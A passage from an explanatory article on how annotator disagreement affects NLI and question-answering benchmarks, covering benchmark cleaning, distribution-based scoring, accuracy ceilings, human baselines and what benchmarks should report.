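| DROP | 250 | 41 | 6 | 209 | 77% |

Vendrow and colleagues attribute most of the problems to questions so open-ended that nobody could list every acceptable answer. In SQuAD2.0, many of the deliberately unanswerable questions were also ambiguous or made no sense. One was "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?", which a worker had apparently created by changing "is" to "isn't" in an answerable question. In their explanation, the researchers don't say how many of the 193 dropped questions were removed because the passage only implied an answer, so the total can't be treated as a count of disputes about implication.

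They also removed questions that an NLI benchmark could have kept. They dropped 352 of 600 questions about photographs. One asked whether a baby had socks on, and they dropped it because there was no way to tell. An NLI benchmark would label the claim that the baby had socks on as neutral for the same reason.

Model errors were much more informative on the cleaned tests. On SQuAD2.0, the average model made 56.2 errors on the original 250 questions and 9.9 on the 164 left after cleaning. One version of o3-mini made 35 errors on those 164, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet made 3. With an unreliable answer key, a developer might have dismissed many of those 35 errors as noise.

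### What removal misses

Both teams inspected only items on which a model's answer differed from the key, so they missed any wrong or disputable label that every model's answer matched. Vendrow and colleagues therefore describe their error counts as lower bounds, and note that all models' answers to an ambiguous question might reflect the same interpretation as the key. Seo and colleagues acknowledge the same gap but report that such cases were rare in preliminary experiments.

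Screening could easily miss the disagreement over the Sir James item. Suppose someone rewrote the claim to explain what "it" was, and all the screening models interpreted Sir James as agreeing with the speaker and labeled the claim entailed. Their labels would match the gold label, so the item would stay in the cleaned benchmark as a clear case, although 35 of 100 annotators chose neutral.

This is a serious risk only if models tend to make the same mistakes. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) found some evidence that they do, in tests of five automatic checkers, including GPT-4-turbo and a version of MiniCheck, on 11 datasets. All five tended to reject supported claims that shared few phrases with the document and to accept unsupported claims that copied much of its wording. For summaries and long answers, the checkers caught only about half of the unsupported claims with the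 most copied wording.

Human annotators can make the same mistake, as they may have done with the claim that the townsfolk of Salisbury think something sounds convincing. If the same repeated words mislead a person and all the models, the screening misses the error. The checkers that Godbole and Jia tested are old, and newer ones may depend less on wording.

In other respects the checkers differed a good deal, which is a reason to screen with several. GPT-4-turbo and the version of MiniCheck tested had almost the same overall accuracy, but they often called different claims unsupported. On 5 of 14 datasets (Godbole and Jia counted one of the 11 as four), fewer than half of the claims flagged by either model were flagged by both. A designer could estimate how many errors remain by asking people to label a random sample of the items on which all the models agreed with the key.

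Another objection is that removing disputed items could leave a test with hardly any implied claims. If a designer kept only items on which at least 80 of 100 annotators agreed, Jiang and de Marneffe's sample would retain just 22 of its 165 items involving a probable inference. That sample consisted of items that had divided the original annotators, so the loss across a whole benchmark would be smaller, but most of the items removed would still involve implied claims.

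Some questions that depend on implied content remain after cleaning. Vendrow and colleagues also cleaned a sample of 200 questions from the Winograd Schema Challenge, which asks what a pronoun refers to, and dropped only 5. In one that they kept, stirring coffee with a pen turns out to be a bad idea "because it got full of ink". "It" could grammatically be the pen or the coffee, but anyone who pictures the scene knows that it is the coffee. Most models they tested, including o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, got this question wrong.

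A cleaned benchmark can therefore test only inferences that nearly everyone draws, not whether a model notices that a claim is disputable. A program that checks summaries will encounter many claims like the betting company's apology, and a high score on ClearFacts would be weak evidence of how it handles them. Seo and colleagues similarly call for more research on testing models with ambiguous claims.

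### Scoring against the label distribution

A new group of 100 annotators splits in almost the same proportions as an earlier group, so a benchmark can test how well a model predicts the split itself. Most NLI models produce a probability for each label, and a common measure of how far these probabilities are from the annotators' shares is Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If p is the share of annotators who chose a label and q is the model's probability for it, KL divergence is the sum of p × log₂(p / q) over the three labels. It is 0 when the probabilities match the shares exactly, and it grows as they differ more.

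The Sir James item has shares of 0.63, 0.35 and 0.02. If a model is 98 percent sure of "entailed" and gives 1 percent to each of the other labels, the sum is

0.63 × log₂(0.63 / 0.98) + 0.35 × log₂(0.35 / 0.01) + 0.02 × log₂(0.02 / 0.01)

which is −0.40 + 1.80 + 0.02, or about 1.41 bits. Almost all of this comes from "neutral", a label that 35 percent of annotators chose and the model nearly ruled out. Three other imaginary models show how this score differs from accuracy:

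| Model's probabilities (entailed, neutral, contradicted) | Matches the gold label? | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 98%, 1%, 1% | Yes | 1.41 |
| 60%, 35%, 5% | Yes | 0.02 |
| 35%, 60%, 5% | No | 0.24 |
| One third each | No single answer | 0.52 |

Accuracy gives the top two models the same credit and the third model none. KL divergence ranks the confident model last, even below the one that gives every label the same probability. That ranking seems right for predicting how readers' answers will split, but harsh for choosing the better answer, because a model that assigns equal probabilities can produce them without using the passage.

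The measure is also very sensitive to rare labels. If a model gave "contradicted" a probability of zero, its divergence would be infinite, because two of the 100 annotators chose that label, possibly by mistake. Jensen-Shannon distance always stays finite because it compares each distribution with the average of the two, but it doesn't distinguish mistakes from minority readings either.

Reliably estimating the share of annotators who would choose each label requires many votes. If the true share for "entailed" is 63 percent, an estimate from 100 votes will typically be off by about 5 percentage points, and one from five votes by about 22. Five votes are often enough to show that an item is disputed, but they give only a rough estimate of the split.

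Training on the share of annotators who chose each label can help a model predict those shares without making its top answer less accurate. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) compared models trained on annotators' full distributions with models trained on single labels, using three datasets of images and text. The models trained on distributions had 32 percent lower KL divergence on average and were at least as accurate on the usual single-label score. Their uncertainty also matched annotators' disagreement more closely from item to item. The paper recommends collecting several labels per item and training on their distribution by default for subjective or contested tasks.

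### Accepting more than one label

Jiang and de Marneffe agree that a single gold label hides too much, but they doubt that percentages are the best replacement. People often need a definite decision. A platform that uses NLI for fact-checking has to decide whether to take down a post, and "63 percent entailed" doesn't settle that. Methods that adjust a model's probabilities to match the share of annotators who chose each label can also make the model look uncertain about items on which nobody disagrees.

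A platform could still turn percentages into a decision, but it would have to choose a threshold. A cautious platform could set a higher threshold than a lenient one, which a single gold label would not allow.

Jiang and de Marneffe tested two alternatives that produce definite labels. One adds a fourth label, "complicated", for disputed items. The other allows an item to have several of the usual labels. In data with 100 votes per item, they counted a label as correct for a disputed item if at least 20 annotators had chosen it. By that rule, both "entailed" and "neutral" are correct for Sir James.

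However, they used only items whose status was clear. Among the 1,599 MultiNLI items with 100 votes, an item counted as agreed if one label had more than 80 votes and as disputed if its leading label had fewer than 60. This excluded 706 items, including any with 63 votes for "entailed". They then added many items with the original five votes, bringing the total to 5,482. These counted as agreed if all five votes matched and as disputed if two labels had at least two votes each.

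They trained RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, once for each alternative and compared the two resulting models with a third, which learned to predict the distribution of labels. They converted the third model's percentages into labels by accepting every label it gave at least 20 percent.

| Test | Trained on definite labels | Trained on the distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Four labels: overall accuracy | 67% | 64% |
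| Four labels: F1 for "complicated" | 62 | 49 |
| Several labels: exact match, one correct label | 69% | 78% |
| Several labels: exact match, two correct labels | 46% | 30% |
| Several labels: exact match, three correct labels | 11% | 5% |

Training on definite labels made the models better at finding disputed items, but in the several-label test it made them worse on items with one correct answer, because they more often added a label that few annotators had chosen. Overall exact-match accuracy was about the same, at 59.4 and 58.6 percent.

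Jiang and de Marneffe prefer the model that can choose several labels to the one with a "complicated" label. The "complicated" label doesn't show which answers are in dispute, and it is probably hard to learn because it covers vague words, probable inferences and missing context. In the run they describe, the four-label model recognized only 492 of 771 complicated items. It gave each item it missed a single ordinary label, so its output didn't show the other reading.

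Jiang and de Marneffe recommend training on definite labels when a user needs definite labels, while *Distributions In, Distributions Out* recommends training on distributions. The two results are compatible, because each team found that a model did best at the kind of output it was trained to produce. The models trained on distributions might also have done better in Jiang and de Marneffe's test with a cut-off other than 20 percent.

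Any cut-off produces odd results near the boundary. On the "wrong church" item, 82 annotators chose entailed and 17 chose neutral. The several-label model predicted both labels, which fairly describes the vote, but this counts as a mistake under the rule because "neutral" was three votes short of the cut-off.

Each annotator can also choose several labels for an item, which may be cheaper than collecting 100 votes. *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (2023) presents AmbiEnt, a set of 1,645 NLI examples for which checkers decided separately whether each label applied. Four checkers labelled the same 50 examples, and Fleiss's kappa was 0.65 for entailed, 0.62 for contradicted and 0.44 for neutral. In another experiment, individual workers could usually recognize that a sentence was ambiguous, and the ambiguity explained much of the variation in their ordinary labels. Because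 one person can often see both readings, the paper argues against treating every uncertain item as a disagreement between people.

An annotator might accept both "entailed" and "neutral" for Sir James. But the lower kappa for "neutral" suggests that people would still disagree about how remote a possibility has to be before they ignore it.

### Decisions that keep a record of dissent

The drawbacks of each treatment are clear in fact-checking, because a user usually wants a verdict. The dataset now called AmbiFC began as a conventional benchmark with one label per item. Thorne, Glockner and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence-based Verification for Real World Information Needs*, took yes-or-no questions people had typed into a search engine and rewrote them as about 11,000 claims, such as "Sweet Italian sausage is the same as mild." Annotators read one section of a Wikipedia article at a time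 and judged whether it supported the claim, refuted it or did neither. They were not supposed to use outside knowledge.

Two annotators read every section, and three more read any section in which someone had found evidence.

| Annotators' labels for a section | Number |
|---|---|
| All the same | 63,201 |
| Split between supported and neutral | 20,366 |
| Split between refuted and neutral | 10,778 |
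| Split between supported and refuted | 6,248 |

In about five in six of the splits, annotators disagreed over whether the section settled the claim at all, as do the annotators of the Sir James item. Fleiss's kappa was 0.36 overall and 0.52 for the introductions of articles, where relevant information is easier to find, so some of the disagreement probably came from people overlooking a sentence.

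Thorne and colleagues resolved the disagreements with MACE, a program that estimates how reliable each annotator is and gives more weight to the reliable ones. They kept the 95 percent of labels with the lowest estimated uncertainty and discarded the rest. A user of the finished dataset can't tell a unanimous label from one decided narrowly. The version published in 2024 as AmbiFC instead keeps the separate annotations, and its creators train models to predict how the annotators divided.

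A distribution can still confuse disagreement between annotators with conflict between sections. For 15 percent of the claims, one section supported the claim and another refuted it. The claim that the legal drinking age is 18 is true of Britain and false of the United States. Annotators could agree completely about each section and still have no single verdict for the claim. Reporting it as "50 percent supported" would wrongly suggest that they were unsure, whereas giving the verdict for each country would answer the question.

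Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position*, propose a way to give one decision without discarding the other views. When judges disagree, a court issues a binding ruling by majority vote and publishes the dissents with it. An AI system could similarly give its verdict along with the strongest competing interpretation and the reasons for it. A fact-checker could report that the company described its tweet as a joke, that many readers would take this as an apology, and that the company never used that word. The platform would still have a decision, and a reader with a stricter standard could reach a different one.

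Xu and colleagues go further and argue that designers should preserve human label variation for its own sake, because it reflects the diversity of human values. They focus mainly on data in which people choose the better of two AI responses. They cite research on two such datasets, where annotators disagreed on more than 30 percent of examples and fewer than a quarter of those disagreements came from error alone. They want designers to recruit annotators as carefully as survey researchers recruit respondents, and to publish every annotator's choices.

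The argument from values is weaker for reading comprehension, because two people who disagree about what a nod means may both want an accurate account of the scene, whereas people who prefer different responses may care about different things. The practical case for publishing every label still applies. A researcher with the separate labels can take a majority vote, remove the disputed items, accept several answers or score against the full distribution, but nobody can recover the 35 neutral votes from a key that contains only the word "entailed".

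## How disagreement limits measured accuracy

If new groups of five annotators kept voting on the Sir James item, about 76 percent of the gold labels they produced would be "entailed". The best a model can do is answer "entailed", which would score about 0.76 on average on this item.

The average of this figure over every item is the accuracy ceiling, the highest expected score the best possible model could get against a given set of gold labels. If g(y) is the chance that the labelling procedure makes y the gold label of an item, the best single answer is the label with the largest g, and

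accuracy ceiling = the average over all items of the largest g(y)

The ceiling is an expected score because the same procedure could have produced many different answer keys, and a benchmark publishes only one of them. A model can score above the ceiling by luck, just as someone can correctly guess more than half of a series of coin tosses.

### A worked example

Suppose a benchmark has two labels, "follows" and "does not follow". On 80 percent of its items, 98 percent of annotators would choose the same label. The other 20 percent are implied claims, on which annotators would split 60 to 40. The annotators work independently, and a model always chooses the label that most annotators would choose.

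If one annotator writes the whole key, the model matches it on 98 percent of the clear items and 60 percent of the implied claims:

0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.904

If five annotators vote, the more popular answer to an implied claim wins when at least three of them choose it, which has a probability of

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.683

The more popular answer wins almost every time on the clear items and 68.3 percent of the time on the implied claims, so the ceiling rises to 0.8 × 1.00 + 0.2 × 0.683, or about 0.937. With 100 votes per item, it wins on 97 or 98 percent of the implied claims.

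| How the gold label is made | Accuracy ceiling | Expected score of one new annotator |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator | 90.4% | 87.3% |
| Majority of five | 93.6% | 89.1% |
| Majority of 100 | About 99.5% | About 90.3% |

All three rows use the same passages, claims and readers. The ceiling rises nine points only because more votes identify the more popular answer more reliably. On every implied claim, 40 percent of readers still disagree with the key, so a ceiling near 100 percent does not mean that readers agree.

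The 87.3 percent in the first row is also the rate at which two annotators agree. They give the same answer on 96.1 percent (0.98² + 0.02²) of the clear items and 52 percent (0.6² + 0.4²) of the implied claims. The model scores higher than 87.3 percent because it never gives the less popular answer. An annotator gives that answer on 40 percent of the implied claims, and then has only a 40 percent chance of matching a second annotator.

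For any number of labels, two annotators from the same pool can't agree on an item at a rate above its accuracy ceiling against a single annotator. If p is the share of annotators who would choose a label, the ceiling is the largest p, and two annotators agree with a probability equal to the sum of p² over the labels. Because the shares add up to 1, this sum can't exceed the largest p. It is lower than the largest p whenever some of the labels annotators choose are more popular than others.

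The hundred-vote data that Nie and colleagues collected give a rough upper limit on measured accuracy for the real benchmarks. The new majority contradicted the gold label often enough that a model always giving the new majority's answer would have scored at most about 96 percent on SNLI's development set and 95 percent on MultiNLI's.

### Why agreement between people is not the limit

Researchers have often treated agreement between annotators as the limit of what a model can achieve. *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) lists papers, university lectures and a textbook's slides that repeat this claim. It also cites an earlier review that found no evidence for the claim and counted 20 systems, in six papers, that had scored above inter-annotator agreement.

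Treating annotator agreement as a ceiling on model scores can lead researchers to replace datasets that are still useful. "SimLex-999", a 2015 paper, argued for a new collection of human judgements of word similarity partly on the grounds that models had reached the "inter-annotator agreement ceiling" on older collections. If agreement isn't a ceiling, the older collections could still have separated better models from worse ones.

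To find out when a model can score higher than annotators' agreement with each other, Richie and colleagues simulated two annotators who sort items into two classes. Each item has a number, and the higher the number, the more likely an annotator is to say yes. Both annotators label 100 test items, and each labels half of 1,000 training items. A simple statistical model learns from the training labels and labels the test items.

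Over 100 runs, the two annotators averaged an F1 score of 0.58 against each other, while the model averaged 0.67 against them. The annotators' labels were noisy, but the noise mostly cancelled out over 1,000 training items, so the model learned which answer was more likely and gave it every time.

These annotators were unrealistically erratic, with a kappa of only 0.16. In a second experiment, the researchers made them more consistent, let one be more lenient than the other, and hid from the model some of the information that the annotators used. They also tested a version of the model that chose its answers partly at random. The model's accuracy was still higher than the agreement between annotators in 46 of 54 combinations. In all eight exceptions, the model lacked information that the annotators had, and in seven of them it also answered partly at random.

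The annotators differed in leniency, which widened the model's lead. If one annotator accepts a nod as agreement and the other doesn't, a model trained on both learns a threshold between theirs, so it is closer to each annotator than they are to each other.

The simulations are far simpler than reading, and a language model can misunderstand a passage in ways that a missing number doesn't capture. But the simulations explain why the mistaken belief seemed plausible for so long. Early models lacked much of what annotators knew, so most of them scored below agreement. Agreement and model scores also rose and fell together across the simulated runs, so low agreement is a reasonable warning that scores will be low.

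Natural Questions, a 2019 benchmark that pairs real search queries with Wikipedia pages, measured how much more accurate pooled judgements can be than one person's. An annotator marks the passage that answers the query, or records that the page has no answer. The benchmark's creators collected labels from 25 people for each of a sample of 139 queries on which a first annotator had marked an answer. Five of the labels for each query served as the answer key, and the other 20 were combined into a "super-annotator". Its answer was the most frequently marked passage if at least eight of the 20 people had marked any passage, and "no answer" otherwise.

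| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator, passages | 80.4% | 67.6% | 73.4% |
| Pooled annotators, passages | 90.0% | 84.6% | 87.2% |
| One annotator, short answers | 63.4% | 52.6% | 57.5% |
| Pooled annotators, short answers | 79.1% | 72.6% | 75.7% |

The creators treated the pooled scores as the effective upper bound on a model's accuracy. Using the single annotator's 73.4 percent instead would have set the limit almost 14 points too low. The pooled score is still an estimate, because 20 people can be wrong about which answer is most popular and a sample of 139 is small.

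The threshold of eight out of 20 looks low because of how the benchmark scores answers. The key requires an answer if at least two of the five people marked one, and it accepts any passage that at least one of them chose. If readers disagree only over whether a particular passage answers the query, a model scores best by giving that passage whenever more than about 31 percent of them would mark it, even if most would reject it. At that share, there is an even chance that two or more of five will mark it.

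Much of this disagreement was the kind that implied claims cause. Four experts judged 31 percent of the marked passages correct but debatable, meaning that one reasonable person could be satisfied with the answer and another could reasonably doubt it. The 25 people tended to split on these passages.

### What a human baseline measures

Many benchmarks publish a human score next to the models' scores, and readers easily take it for the highest score a model can reach. *Entailed Between the Lines* suggests using its checkers' score on implied claims, 94 percent, as an upper bound for models. The best model trained in the paper scored 88.5 percent on such claims, which seems to leave about five points to gain.

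The 94 percent is the score of three people voting together, so it is probably higher than one person's score and lower than a larger group's, and it is not the ceiling. In the made-up benchmark, one new annotator scores 89.1 percent against the five-vote key, three new annotators voting together score 91.0 percent, and the ceiling is 93.6 percent.

Because the 94 percent comes from only 50 claims, the true rate could be anywhere from about 84 to 98 percent. A language model wrote each claim in this collection to fit a label, so the labels didn't come from a vote. Another model could learn how the first model phrases implied claims and match the labels more often than people do. The 94 percent is useful evidence that most of the labels make sense to experts, but a model could still score 96 percent.

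A human baseline is too high if the people being scored also helped write the answer key. In the made-up benchmark, an annotator whose vote is one of the five matches the majority 92.4 percent of the time, compared with 89.1 percent for a new annotator. On the implied claims alone, the figures are 70 and 54 percent.

In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) tested 11 language models as judges on 20 datasets with human ratings. Where a dataset had several ratings per item, typically from three people, they calculated an "upper bound" by comparing individual raters with the combined rating of all of them. GPT-4o exceeded this bound when judging AI-written recipes, with a correlation of 0.78 against 0.65. On a set of summaries checked for factual consistency, its kappa was 0.72, just below the bound of 0.74.

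A model can beat the "upper bound" on recipes because that bound is the score of one typical rater, and a model can easily be closer to the group's combined view than one rater is. For the same reason, the 0.72 on summaries doesn't show that GPT-4o had little room left to improve. Bavaresco and colleagues also warn that people and models may agree because they have the same biases, and that models may have seen published datasets in training.

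Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021), in *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol*, used separate sets of answers to set the gold label and to measure human accuracy. They compared four ways of getting online workers to write multiple-choice questions about a passage, and collected ten answers to each of about 500 questions per method. Four of the ten answers and the question writer's answer decided the gold label. The majority vote of the other six gave the human score, which ranged from 92.8 to 95.9 percent. This is a fair estimate of how well six new people do when they vote, though one person would probably do worse.

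In *SciFigQual-Bench* (Deng, Xu and colleagues, 2026), at least three people rated the quality of each of 1,200 published scientific figures from 1 to 10, partly on whether the caption matches what the figure shows. With the best procedure, GPT-5.6-Sol came within one point of the average human rating on 93.4 percent of the figures, while two human raters came within one point of each other on only 71.5 percent. Comparing these percentages can be misleading because the model was measured against an average rating and each person against another individual's rating.

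Deng and colleagues warn that the two percentages measure different things. An average of several ratings varies less than a single rating, so it is easier to predict. The average ratings also clustered around 8. A program that ignored the figure and always answered 8.13 would have been within one point of the average 87.9 percent of the time. It would even count as better than a person, because it would have missed the average by 0.57 points on a typical figure, while a human rater missed the average of the other raters by 0.70.

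### The square-root bound

All of these figures measure agreement with other people's labels. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021) ask in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* how often annotators are right when nobody knows the true answers. They prove that, under one assumption, the average annotator's accuracy is at most the square root of the average agreement between annotators.

The assumption is that if one annotator is right about an item, another is at least as likely to be right about it as usual. This is often reasonable, because easy items are easy for everyone. The proof then takes three steps:

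1. Two annotators who are both right must agree, so they agree at least as often as they are both right.
2. By the assumption, the chance that both are right is at least the first one's accuracy multiplied by the second one's.
3. Averaged over all pairs of annotators, agreement is therefore at least the square of the average accuracy.

In the made-up benchmark, agreement is 0.873, so the average annotator is right on at most 93.4 percent of the items (the square root of 0.873), whatever the true answers are. If the more popular answer is always the true one, the average annotator is right on 90.4 percent.

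The strict version of the proof also pairs each annotator with themselves, and those pairs always agree. With five annotators, this raises the bound to 94.8 percent. The difference shrinks as the number of annotators grows, and Xu and colleagues use the lower figure for most purposes.

The 93.4 percent is close to the 93.6 percent ceiling for the five-vote key only by coincidence. The square root limits how often people are right, and the ceiling limits how often a model can match a key that people wrote. Neither limits how often a model can be right. A later version of *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* criticises researchers for treating agreement between annotators as the best performance a model can reach.

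The paper also gives a lower bound on a model's true accuracy, which is its score against the key. The two can differ only on items where the key is wrong. On those items, a model gains an undeserved point if it gives the same wrong label and loses a deserved one if it gives the true label. The bound assumes that the model is more likely to give the true label than the key's wrong one.

Together, the two bounds imply that a model scoring above the limit on human accuracy is right more often than the average annotator. On SNLI's test set, the limit was 87.9 percent, or 90.4 percent in the strict version. A 2018 model scored 89.9 percent and a 2020 model scored 91.9 percent. Xu and colleagues report more than 99.9 percent confidence that the 2020 model is more accurate than the average annotator.

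The square of 0.879 is 0.77, so two SNLI annotators agreed only about 77 percent of the time. For years, models had scored far above that agreement rate but still several points below the 96 percent accuracy that the hundred-vote data would allow.

The 99.9 percent covers only the risk that the sample of items was unrepresentative, not the risk that the assumptions are false, and implied claims put both assumptions in doubt. Suppose two annotators are always right on the clear 80 percent of a benchmark's items. The other 20 percent are implied claims, which a lenient annotator always accepts and a strict one always rejects. If half of those claims really follow, each annotator is right on 90 percent of all items. But they agree on only 80 percent, and the square root of 0.80 is 0.894, so the bound is slightly too low. It fails because exactly one of the two annotators is right on each implied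 claim.

The assumption behind the lower bound is even weaker for a model trained on annotators' labels. If annotators mistake repeated words for a paraphrase, both the answer key and the training data will contain that mistake. The model is then likely to give the same wrong label, and its score will overstate how often it is right.

Xu and colleagues found that both assumptions held on two tasks with known answers, in which people and models named the most common colour or shape in a picture. But the models had learned to detect objects in generated images, so nothing in their training would have led them to repeat the human annotators' errors. The researchers recommend rechecking the assumptions on any new task by obtaining some true labels.

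Nobody could supply those labels for many implied claims. The theory requires one right answer per item, but the evidence on lasting disagreement suggests that some claims have two defensible answers. For a claim like the one about Sir James, "more accurate than the average annotator" has no clear meaning until someone decides how sure a reader has to be to count the claim as implied.

### Estimating the ceiling from a few labels

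The made-up benchmark specifies what share of annotators would choose each label, but a real benchmark has perhaps three or five labels per item. The obvious method is to treat the shares among those few labels as the true ones, which overestimates the ceiling. If a large population would split 60 to 40 on a claim, five annotators can only split five to nothing, four to one or three to two, and the larger side averages 70 percent. Across the made-up benchmark, this method gives a single-annotator ceiling of 92.4 percent instead of the true 90.4.

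Scoring the best answer with the same votes that picked it is the same error as letting annotators help write the key that tests them. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) avoids this by randomly splitting each item's annotators into two groups. The first group's labels are used to estimate the share of annotators who choose each label, and the group's most popular label stands in for the best possible answer. The second group's labels are used to score both that answer and the real model's.

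With five annotators on the made-up benchmark, three would choose the answer and two would score it. The three would sometimes pick the less popular label, so their answer would score 88.9 percent, a little below the true ceiling of 90.4 percent. This check tends to give too low a result because an answer chosen by one group can't be expected to beat the best answer when fresh annotators score it. The obvious method tends to give too high a result. In this example it gives 92.4 percent, so the true ceiling lies between the two results.

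Inoshita applied the method to GoEmotions, a dataset in which an average of about 3.4 annotators name the emotion in each short text. With the emotions grouped into seven categories, a widely used model disagreed with a randomly chosen annotator 38.8 percent of the time. Inoshita asked how much of this error any model would have made.

Estimates of how much of the model's error was unavoidable ranged from 38 to 103 percent, depending almost entirely on the statistical method. The methods differed in how they corrected for having so few labels and in whether they tried to remove careless ones. The lowest estimate would leave plenty of room for improvement, while the highest would mean that the model had already beaten the best possible score. The only claim that held under every check was that at least about a third of the error was unavoidable.

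Naming an emotion is more subjective than judging most claims about a passage, so these percentages don't apply to NLI. The instability is still a problem for any benchmark with three to five labels per item, and collecting more labels is the most direct remedy. The scoring rule also has to stay fixed. Inoshita separates results for scores against one random annotator, a majority vote and the full label distribution, because the ceiling for one is a poor estimate of the ceiling for another.

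Each ceiling is specific to the annotators, the information they had, their instructions and the labels. Golf fans and people who know nothing about golf would produce different ceilings for claims about the Masters.

### Scores above the ceiling

A score slightly above the ceiling may be luck. On a version of the made-up benchmark with 1,000 items and a five-vote key, the best possible model would typically score within about 0.7 points of 93.6 percent, so luck could easily explain a score of 94 percent, but a score of 97 percent would need another explanation.

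Inoshita treats any result clearly above the ceiling as a warning of a problem, not as evidence of superhuman performance. The estimated ceiling may be wrong, the model may have seen the test labels, or the model and the ceiling may have been scored differently. Leaked labels are a real risk for older benchmarks, whose development sets have been public for years with all five votes attached.

The ceiling in the worked example assumes that every vote comes from a random reader, but in SNLI and MultiNLI one of the five votes comes from the person who wrote the claim to fit a label. If writers phrase their claims differently depending on the label, a model can learn those habits and predict that vote from the wording.

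*Entailed Between the Lines* reports that a model shown only the claims, without the passages, chose the right label for 70.9 percent of SNLI and 64.2 percent of MultiNLI, where random guessing would get about a third right. Some of this accuracy may be legitimate, since a few claims are implausible whatever the passage says. But a model that recognises how writers word "entailed" claims has some chance of guessing the gold label on a disputed item without deciding what the passage implies, so its score could exceed a ceiling based on readers' opinions.

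Better reading can't explain a score above the ceiling, and once a model reads better than the people who wrote the key, further improvement can lower its score. Suppose the 40 percent are right about every implied claim in the made-up benchmark, perhaps because the other 60 percent overlook the same word. A model that is always right would match the five-vote key on nearly all the clear items but on only 32 percent of the implied claims. It would score 86.3 percent, below an ordinary annotator's 89.1 percent.

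### Failures below the ceiling

A model that scores near the ceiling may still make errors that matter. Two imaginary models each score 90 percent against the five-vote key. Model A gets every clear item right but guesses at random on implied claims. Model B gives the more popular answer to every implied claim but gets about one in 22 clear items wrong.

| | All items | Clear items | Implied claims |
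|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 93.6% | 100% | 68.3% |
| One new annotator | 89.1% | 98.0% | 53.7% |
| Model A | 90.0% | 100% | 50.0% |
| Model B | 90.0% | 95.4% | 68.3% |

Both models score 3.6 points below the ceiling and slightly above a human annotator. A developer who saw only the first column might blame disputed labels for most of their errors. That would be right for Model A, but the developer would miss that it can't judge implied claims at all. Model B gets about 36 items in every 1,000 wrong on claims that nearly every reader gets right. Model A is therefore the better choice for checking summaries of medical records, at least for stated claims, but the overall scores don't show this.

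Nangia and colleagues found failures like Model B's in a real test. They scored RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, on all the questions with ten answers and again on only those where the annotators were unanimous. If disputed labels had caused most of RoBERTa's errors, the gap between it and people should have nearly disappeared on the unanimous questions.

| How workers wrote the questions | Gap to human score, all questions | Gap, unanimous questions |
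|---|---|---|
| No special procedure | 8.7 points | 7.0 points |
| Workers also justified each question | 8.9 points | 5.5 points |
| Workers trained with feedback from other workers | 11.3 points | 9.7 points |
| Workers trained with feedback from experts | 12.2 points | 13.9 points |

The gap narrowed for three of the four sets but remained large. For the hardest set it widened, with people scoring 99.3 percent and the model 85.4 percent. The model got about 90 of that set's 464 questions wrong, and about 40 of those errors were on unanimous questions. A stronger model, UnifiedQA, made fewer errors, but its gap on the hardest set also widened, from 3.0 to 6.7 points.

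These models are old, and the researchers chose multiple-choice questions partly because they expected fewer disputes than in NLI. The exact gaps are therefore weak evidence about current systems. However, systems in other tests also made errors where disagreement was absent or reduced. The best system in the study of French court decisions gave about a third of its wrong yes answers on passages where the experts had agreed, and one version of o3-mini still made 35 errors on the cleaned SQuAD2.0 questions.

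### What a benchmark should report

Along with an accuracy figure and a human score, a benchmark's designers should report how many people labelled each item, how those labels became the gold label, whether the claim's writer had a vote, and how many items they dropped for lack of a majority. Without these facts, readers can't tell which row of the first table in this section applies.

Benchmark developers should also describe the human score precisely. One person's score, a voting group's score and the accuracy ceiling are different figures, and all three are worth publishing when there are enough labels. The people whose answers are scored should not have written the answer key. A range better reflects the uncertainty in the ceiling than a single number does, because with three or five labels per item the estimate depends heavily on the method.

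Benchmarks should report scores for clear and disputed items in separate columns, as in the table for Models A and B. The votes that decided the gold label are a poor way to sort items, because an implied claim that would split a large group 60 to 40 gets five matching votes about 9 percent of the time. Extra labels from new annotators would sort the items more reliably, and designers could save money by collecting them for only a random sample of a few hundred items.

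The score of a simple program, such as one that sees only the claim or one that always gives the same answer, is a useful addition and takes almost no work to produce. In the figure-quality benchmark, a score of 93.4 percent was only 5.5 points higher than that of a program that never looked at a figure.
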